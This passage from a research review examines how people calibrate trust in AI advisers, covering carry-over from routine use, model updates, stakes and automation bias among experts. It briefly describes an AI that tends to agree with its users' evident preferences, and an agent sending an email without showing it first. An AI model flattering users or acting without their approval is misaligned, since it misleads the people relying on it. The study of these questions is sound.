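These studies used questions with right answers. A decision about an irreversible agreement also depends on how much risk to accept and whose interests to put first. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people can predict an AI's choices on such matters. Participants made their own decisions in problems about risk, strategy, waiting for rewards and sharing money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

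In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected it to choose as they did themselves. Those who took more risk, for example, tended to predict that the AI would take more risk too. He and colleagues express both errors in one equation:

predicted AI choice = average human choice + s × (own choice − average human choice) + t × (AI's actual choice − average human choice)

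A user with accurate beliefs has an s of 0 and a t of 1. Suppose the average person would invest 50 out of 100 in a risky project, a cautious official would invest 20, and the AI would invest 80. If the official has an s of 0.4 and a t of 0.3, she predicts that the AI will invest 50 − 12 + 9 = 47. She underestimates how far the AI differs from both most people and herself.

This error can make a better AI more harmful. Suppose an official with average preferences would lose 10 units, in effort and mistakes, by making a decision herself, and 30 by leaving it to the AI. In He and colleagues' model, losses grow with the square of the distance from the best choice, so with a t of 0.6 she expects to lose only 36% of the true amount, or 10.8 units, by using the AI, and she decides for herself. If the developer then brings the AI's choices closer to people's and the true loss falls to 24, she expects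 to lose 8.6, leaves the decision to the AI, and loses 14 more units than before.

People can wrongly assume that an AI shares their priorities before they have ever used it, so misperceived alignment isn't itself carry-over. But routine use may do little to correct it, since routine work seldom reveals a system's priorities. He et al. found that participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices more accurately or project their own preferences onto it less. They compared people who already differed in experience, so this doesn't prove that experience has no effect.

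In some cases, an official may be able to remedy this simply by asking the AI how it would make several trade-offs and comparing its answers with her own. This would reveal a difference in stated priorities, but not whether the AI would apply those priorities to the agreement.

### From one system to another

An office may also use several AI systems, and experience with one may affect trust in the rest. Trust is component-specific if people judge each system by its own record, and system-wide if they judge all the systems by their combined record. Lee and See describe process-plant operators who showed component-specific trust: they kept trusting other controllers after one developed a fault. More recent studies have found that trust spreads between systems, but they asked people to watch or read about the systems rather than operate them.

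Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, tested whether one device's success raises trust in another. In an online experiment, 600 people rated their trust in two machines before and after watching one of them, an animated self-driving car, park between four cones. The second machine was another vehicle for half of the participants and a delivery drone for the others. After the car parked successfully, trust in the second machine rose about as much for the drone as for the vehicle, whereas Soh and colleagues found that trust spread more between similar tasks.

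Several things might explain why similarity didn't matter. Some participants described both the car and the drone as kinds of automatic driving, and the researchers didn't check whether participants realized that the second vehicle was a different machine. More importantly, every participant watched a success. Without a group that rated the machines twice and saw nothing in between, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the car's performance rather than from growing familiarity with the machines and the questions.

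The comparison between on-screen characters is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. Some participants saw one character move from the car to the second machine, others saw a different character in charge of each, and the rest saw none. General trust in the second machine rose less with two characters than with one that moved, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no character. The characters also did not significantly affect whether participants expected the second machine to succeed at its task. A shared identity may therefore help general trust carry over, but have less effect on expectations about a particular task.

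*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines how people generalize from failures of AI in government. It reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, several using real news articles. One case it describes is an Arkansas system that wrongly cut disability benefits. Some participants learned that an algorithm had failed, and others learned that a human official had. The first group was more likely to expect failure from a different algorithm than the second group was to expect it from a different official.

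Longoni and colleagues explain this by how people see groups. Participants rated how far algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves at 1.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for other people. Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If all algorithms seem alike, people would treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest. This differs from algorithm aversion, in which people lose trust in the algorithm they saw fail.

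The researchers consider this overgeneralization, since government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. That fairly described specialized benefit calculators, but it is less clearly true of offices whose assistants all run on the same few language models. If two ministries use the same model under different names, a serious mistake in one is good evidence about the other, and an official who ignored it because the products look different would be generalizing too little.

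Distrust from using one system can also spread to others. Biswas and colleagues describe a "one bad apple" effect reported by Richardson and colleagues, in which people who used several algorithms for different prediction tasks became less willing to use unrelated ones after one performed badly. This seemed to happen because the bad performance lowered people's confidence that humans and AI can achieve things together. Biswas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI in general, more than they did to other people after seeing a person do the same.

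### Whether success spreads as readily as failure

Bootstrapping depends on trust spreading after a success. The studies of transfer between systems don't show whether a success raises trust in another system as readily as a failure lowers it, because Okuoka and colleagues tested only successes and Longoni and colleagues tested only failures. They also used different systems, questions and measures, so comparing the sizes of their effects would mean little. To make that comparison, an experimenter would have to show some people a success and others a failure by the same system, then measure how far each changed trust in a second system compared with people who saw neither.

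BERT predicted that wrong answers change more beliefs than right ones, which suggests that a single failure has more effect than a single success. The difference should be large for a trusted system. Suppose an official expects 95% of an AI's outputs to be right, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen 100 of them. A right output raises her estimate by 0.05 percentage points, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.94, about 19 times as much. But she should see 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the two effects cancel out over time.

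They cancel out only if the official sees the mistakes, and she will miss most of them if she checks few outputs. A dramatic failure may therefore damage trust in many systems at once, while ordinary failures go unnoticed and don't affect trust at all.

### When a new version inherits a record

The office's supplier will probably update the system at some point, and part of the track record will then come from a model that the officials no longer use. Pareek and colleagues provide some evidence on how people react to an update. In their experiment with familiar and unfamiliar pictures, most participants saw a message after the AI's accuracy had fallen and before it recovered. The message was an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the model had been updated. In both the shapes task and the animals task, 30 people saw each message and 30 saw none.

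The AI performed identically afterwards for everyone, but trust recovered by different amounts. In both tasks, people who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more on the seven-point scale than those who had seen no message. A promise had little effect, and people who read a denial trusted the AI about one point less than those who read about an update. Trust after the announced update was higher than it had been before the AI's accuracy fell, but the published tests compare the messages with one another and don't establish how much higher.

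Participants' comments suggest two reasons. Some expected a technical change to improve the answers but doubted that a machine could keep a promise. The update also gave them an explanation for the earlier mistakes, and one person wrote that it made the AI seem less likely to be giving wrong answers on purpose. Participants who read about the update also waited six seconds for it to take effect, which may have made it more convincing.

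An announced update should make people less certain, because the new version may have lost old strengths as well as old faults. These participants could check whether the update was real, and what it had changed, only from the familiar pictures they saw afterwards. They may have blamed the failures on the old model but still credited the new one with the successes. A new model would then keep the trust earned by the old one without the doubts. Or they may have ignored the whole record and trusted the word "updated". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody read about an update after seeing only good performance.

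The second case would be more common for the office. The officials have had eight good months, and then they get a notice that the system now runs on an improved model. The notice may be accurate, since newer models usually do better on standard tests, but the new model could still be worse at a particular task. The officials' 900 summaries are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions fail in similar ways. If the notice raises their trust, the officials could check the system less often just when they know least about it. An experimenter could test this by telling half the users of a reliable assistant about an update, secretly lowering its accuracy for some people in each half, and recording how often everyone opens the original documents.

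## Experiments and surveys that vary the stakes

Officials who have stopped checking most summaries might start checking again when the question is about an irreversible agreement. If high-stakes decisions reliably make people reassess their adviser, trust carried over from routine work is less dangerous. Vafa and colleagues could not test this, because they applied their weights for high-stakes mistakes only after participants had given their estimates.

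Higher stakes could also make people more cautious without reducing carry-over. Suppose 70% of experienced users and 55% of newcomers follow an AI's advice on an agreement that the government can cancel. If 50% and 35% follow the same advice on an agreement that it cannot cancel, both groups have become more cautious, but experience still adds 15 percentage points. If the figures are instead 40% and 38%, the higher stakes have made experienced users reassess, and experience adds only 2 points. Most studies of stakes did not compare experienced users with newcomers, so at best they can show whether people become more cautious, not whether they set their routine experience aside.

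### Trust in imagined decisions

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries about twelve imagined uses of algorithms. Six had low stakes, such as suggesting restaurants or music and sorting email. The other six had high stakes, such as supporting court decisions, recommending whom to hire, controlling a self-driving car's brakes and deciding which patients should get care first. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm regularly and to recommend it. They also answered 14 questions testing their knowledge of statistics.

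Participants trusted the algorithms less when the stakes were high, and the gap was wider among those who knew more statistics. When the description included a sentence about the algorithm's method, the gap in the researchers' model was only 0.25 points for someone who got every statistics question wrong, 0.86 for someone who got half of them right, and 1.47 for someone who got them all right. Greater statistical knowledge was associated with more trust at low stakes and less trust at high stakes.

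Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that people who understand statistics know that a model can be accurate on average and still fail badly in an individual case. Careless answering could produce the same pattern, because someone who rushes through a long online survey will get more statistics questions wrong and may also give every algorithm a similar rating, whatever the stakes.

Survey respondents rated their familiarity with AI, data and algorithms on a five-point scale, but the survey did not give them experience with a system. Each extra point of familiarity went with 0.55 points more trust. The statistical model did not test whether this difference shrank when the stakes were high, which is the question that matters for carry-over. The link may also arise because people who already trust algorithms are more likely to learn about them.

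Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, found an apparently opposite effect of stakes. They gave 1,491 American adults three short news items, one each about linguistics, medicine and dating. A randomly chosen group read about AI advances: the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots used as romantic partners. The others read about non-AI advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less, but the difference was smallest in medicine, where mistakes would do the most harm, and largest in dating.

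### Separating stakes from domain

These results don't necessarily conflict, because both studies changed the domain whenever they changed the stakes. A court and a restaurant app differ in how much harm a mistake can do, who suffers from it, whether people think the decision needs human judgement, and how often they have used such an algorithm. Cancer screening has higher stakes than a dating chatbot, but its benefits are also much easier to see. Nikolova and Angrisani found that excitement explained the largest share of the difference in trust between AI and other advances in medicine, while perceived benefit to society explained the largest share for dating.

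The two studies also differ in what they asked: Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues asked people whether they would trust an algorithm with particular decisions, while Nikolova and Angrisani asked about trust in a scientific advance. Someone may be glad that researchers have built a cancer detector and still want a doctor to read their own scan. Nikolova and Angrisani's gaps also depend on the non-AI story used for comparison in each field. If the non-AI medical story had been less convincing, the AI one would have looked better.

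Even within one high-stakes domain, trust can vary with the kind of judgement a case needs. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, participants trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, with average ratings of 6.64 and 5.71. They trusted the algorithm less when a case was emotionally complex than when it was simple, but technical complexity made no significant difference. An official might likewise distrust an AI's advice on a treaty because the question seems political, but accept its advice on whether a dam is safe because that question seems technical, even if the stakes are just as high.

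An experimenter could separate stakes from domain by giving participants agreements that differ only in the withdrawal clause. One version would let the government leave after a year, and the other would bind it permanently. The domain and most of the analysis would stay the same, so a difference in reliance would be much easier to attribute to the stakes.

### Mistakes when more is at risk

The seriousness of past mistakes may also affect trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. This mistake was severe for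 some participants and minor for others, according to a separate group of 117 people.

Freel and colleagues found that trust depended on the severity and timing of the mistake as well as on accuracy. They warn that a designer could raise trust by arranging for a sequence to end well. An official's trust on the day she asks about the agreement might therefore depend more on last week's summaries than on those from the previous eight months. But the track record in this experiment was only 14 images long, and each of the 16 conditions had about 23 participants. Freel and colleagues also cite earlier studies that disagree about whether early or late mistakes reduce trust more.

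An adviser might lose more trust after a mistake when the stakes are higher. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients while they watched a technician scan for a blood clot. The technician worked alone, with an AI that monitored the scan automatically, or with an AI the technician could consult. In half the conditions, the technician made a mistake and then corrected it, so every scan ended successfully. The researchers combined the results with those of a similar experiment on academic advising with 157 participants.

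Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the human expert in both domains, with no systematic difference in the size of the effect. The medical setting may not have felt risky enough to make a difference, since participants were only imagining that they were patients. The experiments also differed in format, with participants using an interactive interface for the advising task but watching a video of the scan. The expert's mistakes had comparatively little effect on trust in the AI, which was reasonable because the AI had made none. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would react to an AI's own mistake in medicine.

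### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Participants in these studies rated their trust, but such ratings do not always predict behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without any discussion. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

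Higher trust in the AI therefore did not detectably change what people did with money. However, human advice had no detectable effect either, so advice may seldom change people's minds about this kind of decision. Average donations could also have stayed the same if advisers persuaded some people to give more and others to give less.

### Following a robot in an emergency

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) came closest to testing whether people rely on a machine in an emergency after using it for something routine. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), participants followed a robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Nobody told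 the participants the real purpose of the study.

In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly on the way to the conference room. It went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one. While participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, and participants could follow its directions or leave the way they had come in.

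All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. Robinette says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that he had expected some people to trust the robot as a guide, but not all of them.

The researchers then tried other failures with 16 more people. Some saw the robot stop moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette reports in R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

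This is strong evidence that an apparent emergency doesn't always make people reassess a machine. Despite the small sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 89% of similar people would follow the robot in the main experiment's conditions. The effect of the robot's earlier performance is less certain. If poor guidance had reduced the share who followed from 100% to 80%, there would still have been about a 1 in 18 chance that all 13 participants who received it would follow the robot.

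The experiment does not show that trust carried over from the routine task. People behaved identically whether their earlier experience of the robot was good or bad, and no group first met it during the smoke-filled emergency. Newcomers might also have followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide. The researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency, according to their university, Georgia Tech. Its label and the university setting could have created that authority without any track record.

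If this explanation is right, it creates a different problem for bootstrapping trust. A government that introduces an adviser gradually expects officials to learn from the adviser's mistakes on small decisions. The 13 participants who saw the robot go the wrong way had a similar chance to learn, but it did not change what they did when the decision seemed to matter.

It is unclear how realistic the emergency seemed to participants. They had come to a university for a study that involved following a robot, so some may have thought they were still supposed to follow it. Others may have guessed the smoke was artificial. Anyone who did not believe there was a fire had little to lose by following the robot.

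Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, simulated evacuations in a virtual maze and let people choose whether to follow a robot guide. Georgia Tech reports that, in simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People may judge a machine by its record when they are calm but not when they are frightened and hurried. Or they may have followed the real robot because it was in front of them and part of a study they had agreed to join.

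Officials would usually have weeks to decide on an agreement, far longer than somebody who opens a door and sees smoke. The evacuation experiment is a better guide to how they might use an AI adviser in a crisis, such as a missile warning or a bank run, when they have to act within minutes.

### Following a chatbot's personal advice

People who ask a chatbot about their health or career have time to reconsider its advice, and their decisions have real consequences. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes talking to the language model GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat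 its advice with caution.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the first group's share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers separated the severity of a problem from the stakes of the advice. They measured severity by combining participants' own ratings with those of a language model that read the conversations. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity and least likely when they considered the problem very severe, but even then 62% said they had followed it. To measure stakes, the researchers had language models estimate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. They found no clear relationship between stakes and whether people followed the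 advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high or very high.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not assign people to high-stakes or low-stakes advice, and those with a serious problem may have been more motivated to act, which could hide any extra caution. Most problems were also not very serious, and very few participants received advice in the highest-stakes category.

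These stakes also differ from the size of the loss if the advice is wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to see a doctor about chest pain and, on another occasion, to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Seeing a doctor may take longer, but stopping the medicine could do far more harm if the advice is wrong. A person who follows the first piece of advice and ignores the second is responding to the possible harm, although a measure based partly on time might not show it.

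Participants may have been right to follow the advice so often. The researchers estimate that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anybody saw them. The trial therefore shows that people follow a chatbot's advice on serious matters, but it did not test whether they would notice dangerous advice. Participants may also have accepted suggestions they already agreed with, or said they followed the advice because they thought that was the expected answer.

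Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower wellbeing than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no clear difference. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not, but this was equally true in the control group. Those who followed the advice may already have been more motivated to change their lives.

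Participants with more experience of chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice, though the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero. They may have learned to rely on chatbots through routine use, but it is equally possible that people who like following a chatbot's advice use one more often. The trial could not separate these explanations because participants had gained their experience before it began.

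### Delegating to an agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks that varied in stakes using OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send messages and run commands on a computer. None of the students had used it before. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result, among other things.

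| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish to approve actions | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend an internship | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

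The students' trust in the agent varied by task, but it did not rise or fall consistently with the stakes. They trusted the agent least with the email, where the stakes were moderate. They trusted it about as much with the assignment, which had the highest stakes, as with the low-stakes tasks. Their wish to check results did not differ significantly between any of the tasks.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become wary when an action is irreversible and other people can see it. The agent sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students mentioned this as a risk. In the assignment task, the agent only identified a file, and the student could check the choice before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to identify the cause. The agent may also have done the email task less well, since students rated its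 success at 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 on every other task. That could explain some of the drop in trust, but not why students so strongly wanted to approve the email before it was sent.

If the researchers are right, people may be much less careful about what an AI advises than about what it does. An AI that recommends accepting an irreversible agreement takes no irreversible action itself, because the government signs the document. Like the student with the assignment, the official can check the recommendation before acting on it, but receiving it doesn't prompt her to stop as an email sent without permission would.

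At the end of the session, the students mostly agreed that the agent was more appropriate for low-stakes tasks than for high-stakes ones, with an average of 4.05 out of 5. Yet they had just trusted it about as much on the highest-stakes task as on the low-stakes ones. They may not have thought of the assignment as high-stakes, since the files were invented and nobody would receive a grade. Officials could similarly agree with a rule against relying on AI for important decisions but fail to recognize a particular decision as important when they ask AI about it.

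### Whether stakes interrupt carry-over

Only designs in which people first use a system for routine work and then face higher stakes can test whether the stakes interrupt carry-over.

| Study | How the stakes varied | What researchers measured | Earlier experience with the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues | Different imagined uses | Stated trust | None |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | Different fields of research | Stated trust | None |
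| Freel and colleagues | Imagined role and severity of the mistake | Stated trust | 14 images, with no change of stakes afterwards |
| Kim and colleagues | Medicine or academic advising | Ratings of the expert and the AI | None beyond the scene they judged |
| Robinette and colleagues | A routine walk, then an apparent fire | Whether people followed the robot | One journey a few minutes earlier |
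| Luettgau and colleagues | Participants' own problems | Reported advice-following | None in the study |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Five student tasks | Ratings after each task | Earlier tasks in the same session |

The evacuation experiment is the only one in the table that measured behaviour after a routine task with the same machine. Pochampally and colleagues' students also gained some experience during the experiment, but they spent less than an hour with the agent, and there were no newcomers to compare them with. Akbulut and colleagues raised the stakes slightly after five days of chatbot use by giving people a task that seemed to affect their bonus, but they had no comparison group of newcomers either.

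A direct test would need four groups: experienced users and newcomers, each with a low-stakes or a high-stakes version of the same decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in carry-over from 15 percentage points to 2, as in the example of the two agreements, an experimenter would need about 430 people per group, or roughly 1,700 in all. If high stakes only halved carry-over, the experimenter would need a total of more than 5,000. Half of the participants would have to use the system for weeks beforehand.

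The high-stakes version would also need a loss that people care about. Luettgau and colleagues say that deliberately varying the seriousness of people's problems would be ethically very difficult. An experimenter could instead vary a bonus, so that the same wrong answer costs some participants 50 cents and others 50 dollars. This would show whether people check more carefully when they have more to lose, but 50 dollars is still far smaller than the loss from a bad agreement, and the participant would bear it instead of a whole country.

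## Experiments with physicians, officials and security specialists

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. People who make consequential decisions usually know their subject, so a treaty lawyer might judge an AI's advice on a withdrawal clause by reading the clause, whatever she thinks of the AI's summaries. If professionals generally do this, carry-over matters less for them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts also become complacent, which is a reason to doubt that they do, but experiments on professional judgement test this more directly.

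Subject expertise, such as knowledge of treaty law, could protect an official by helping her recognize when a piece of advice is wrong. AI expertise, such as knowing how language models fail, could also protect her by helping her anticipate errors. Many officials have subject expertise but lack AI expertise.

### Experience in reading scans

Radiologists are a good test of subject expertise, because the evidence they need is in the image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign to malignant. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

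| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the least experienced radiologists did worse than the simulated AI alone, and the most experienced did hardly any better.

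These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, which probably raised accuracy. If very experienced radiologists can rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points rather than 37. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether this made them rely on the system more.

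*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

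The least and most experienced readers therefore did equally well on these scans when they worked alone, but they reacted differently when the AI disagreed with them. The most experienced readers may simply have been more confident in their own judgement. With 30 readings per group, though, each group probably had only three people.

Small samples could explain why very experienced readers resisted wrong advice completely in one experiment and only partly in the other. The kind of advice may also matter. A mark on a scan shows the reader exactly what to inspect, while a rating for a whole mammogram does not. An AI's advice on a treaty could take either form. An official can check a claim that clause 14 forbids withdrawal by reading the clause, but she can't check a recommendation to accept the treaty by looking in any one place.

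When people change their minds after seeing AI advice, they may have learned something from it or merely deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another reason or no clear one. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some residents became surer of the same opinion without finding anything new in the image.

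### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Their 9,000 participants were ordinary adults, not security specialists, from nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

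Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it, and experience using it or programming into one measure of AI background. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations, people in the middle after 25%, and people with the highest scores after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

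With familiarity, measured by how much people had heard or read about AI, the figure rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, before falling to 22%. Months of routine office work with an AI system might similarly make officials familiar with it without teaching them how it fails. But the researchers did not assign anyone a level of familiarity, so people with different levels may also differ in other ways.

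The curve counts changes after both good and bad advice, so its peak isn't necessarily a peak in automation bias. Among participants who did poorly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were from a wrong answer to a right one, which is no better than chance when the advice is right half the time. For those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. This suggests that AI knowledge helps people choose which advice to follow, though only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

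Skill at the task also reduced reliance on the AI. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of its recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all of them right.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for military personnel on such a simple task. A later experiment casts doubt on this. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

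In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer after an estimated 8.3% of wrong AI recommendations (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public after 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

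The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to evidence about the adviser. Some recommendations came from an AI or analyst that had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and others from one still being tested. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often for the tested adviser, while the public responded almost equally to both. An official who reacted as the cadets did would ask whether anyone had tested the AI on treaty advice, rather than whether it was good in general.

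Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little basis for rejecting wrong advice.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, neither of which predicted errors by itself. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the effect of skill. The samples also differed in timing, since the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

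The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds with AI advice. This figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it, and so agreed with the advice, since the number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The same problem probably makes the gap in automation bias look too small, because wrong advice can mislead only participants who start with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often.

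*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free recommendations from a language model or recommendations containing errors. Physicians in both groups could decide whether to use them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. This design measures how much wrong advice harms trained physicians' diagnoses. It cannot measure whether AI training protects them, because every participant had been trained and testing that would require assigning the training at random.

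### Advice that confirms an existing view

In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they chose between two places to intercept the offender, with help from a mock AI that predicted escape routes. Officers trusted and followed its recommendation more when it matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no difference.

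Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers were prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes, rather than automation bias. This is reassuring about blind trust, but following advice one agrees with is weak evidence of trust, because an officer who would have chosen the same place without the AI has not relied on it.

Even an unbiased official would behave this way. Suppose she is 80% sure that accepting an agreement is right, and expects the AI to be right about such questions 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to her own. If the AI recommends acceptance, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 92%. If it recommends refusal, her confidence falls to 57%, which still favours acceptance. She therefore follows the AI when it agrees with her and overrules it when it doesn't, although she trusts it equally in both cases. She should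 also rate a recommendation to accept as more trustworthy, since it has a 92% chance of being right, compared with 43% for a recommendation to refuse.

Officials may have reasons besides trust to follow advice they agree with. They can cite it if a superior questions the decision, and they avoid having to defend a disagreement. To separate these motives from trust, researchers need to record people's opinions before they see the advice, then measure how far those opinions move, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their aircraft identification experiment.

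The calculation also depends on the AI's errors being unrelated to the official's. If her question makes her preference obvious, and the AI tends to go along with its users, its agreement is almost no evidence that she is right. She would be wrong to raise her confidence from 80% to 92%, and like the residents who became more confident without seeing anything new, she might stop looking for problems.

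Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it selective adherence when people follow advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. They asked participants to evaluate teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which the researchers interpret as a lack of automation bias. This is a narrower test than counting how often people act on wrong advice, because participants could defer too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

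In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This was equally true of human and algorithmic advice, so special trust in algorithms can't explain the pattern. The researchers did not find this selective adherence in a later experiment with civil servants, so the evidence that officials behave this way is weak.

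Selective adherence would make an office's records a misleading measure of trust. Officials might follow the AI in 90% of cases because it usually tells them what they already think. That rate would then be little help in predicting what they would do if the AI disagreed with them about an important agreement.

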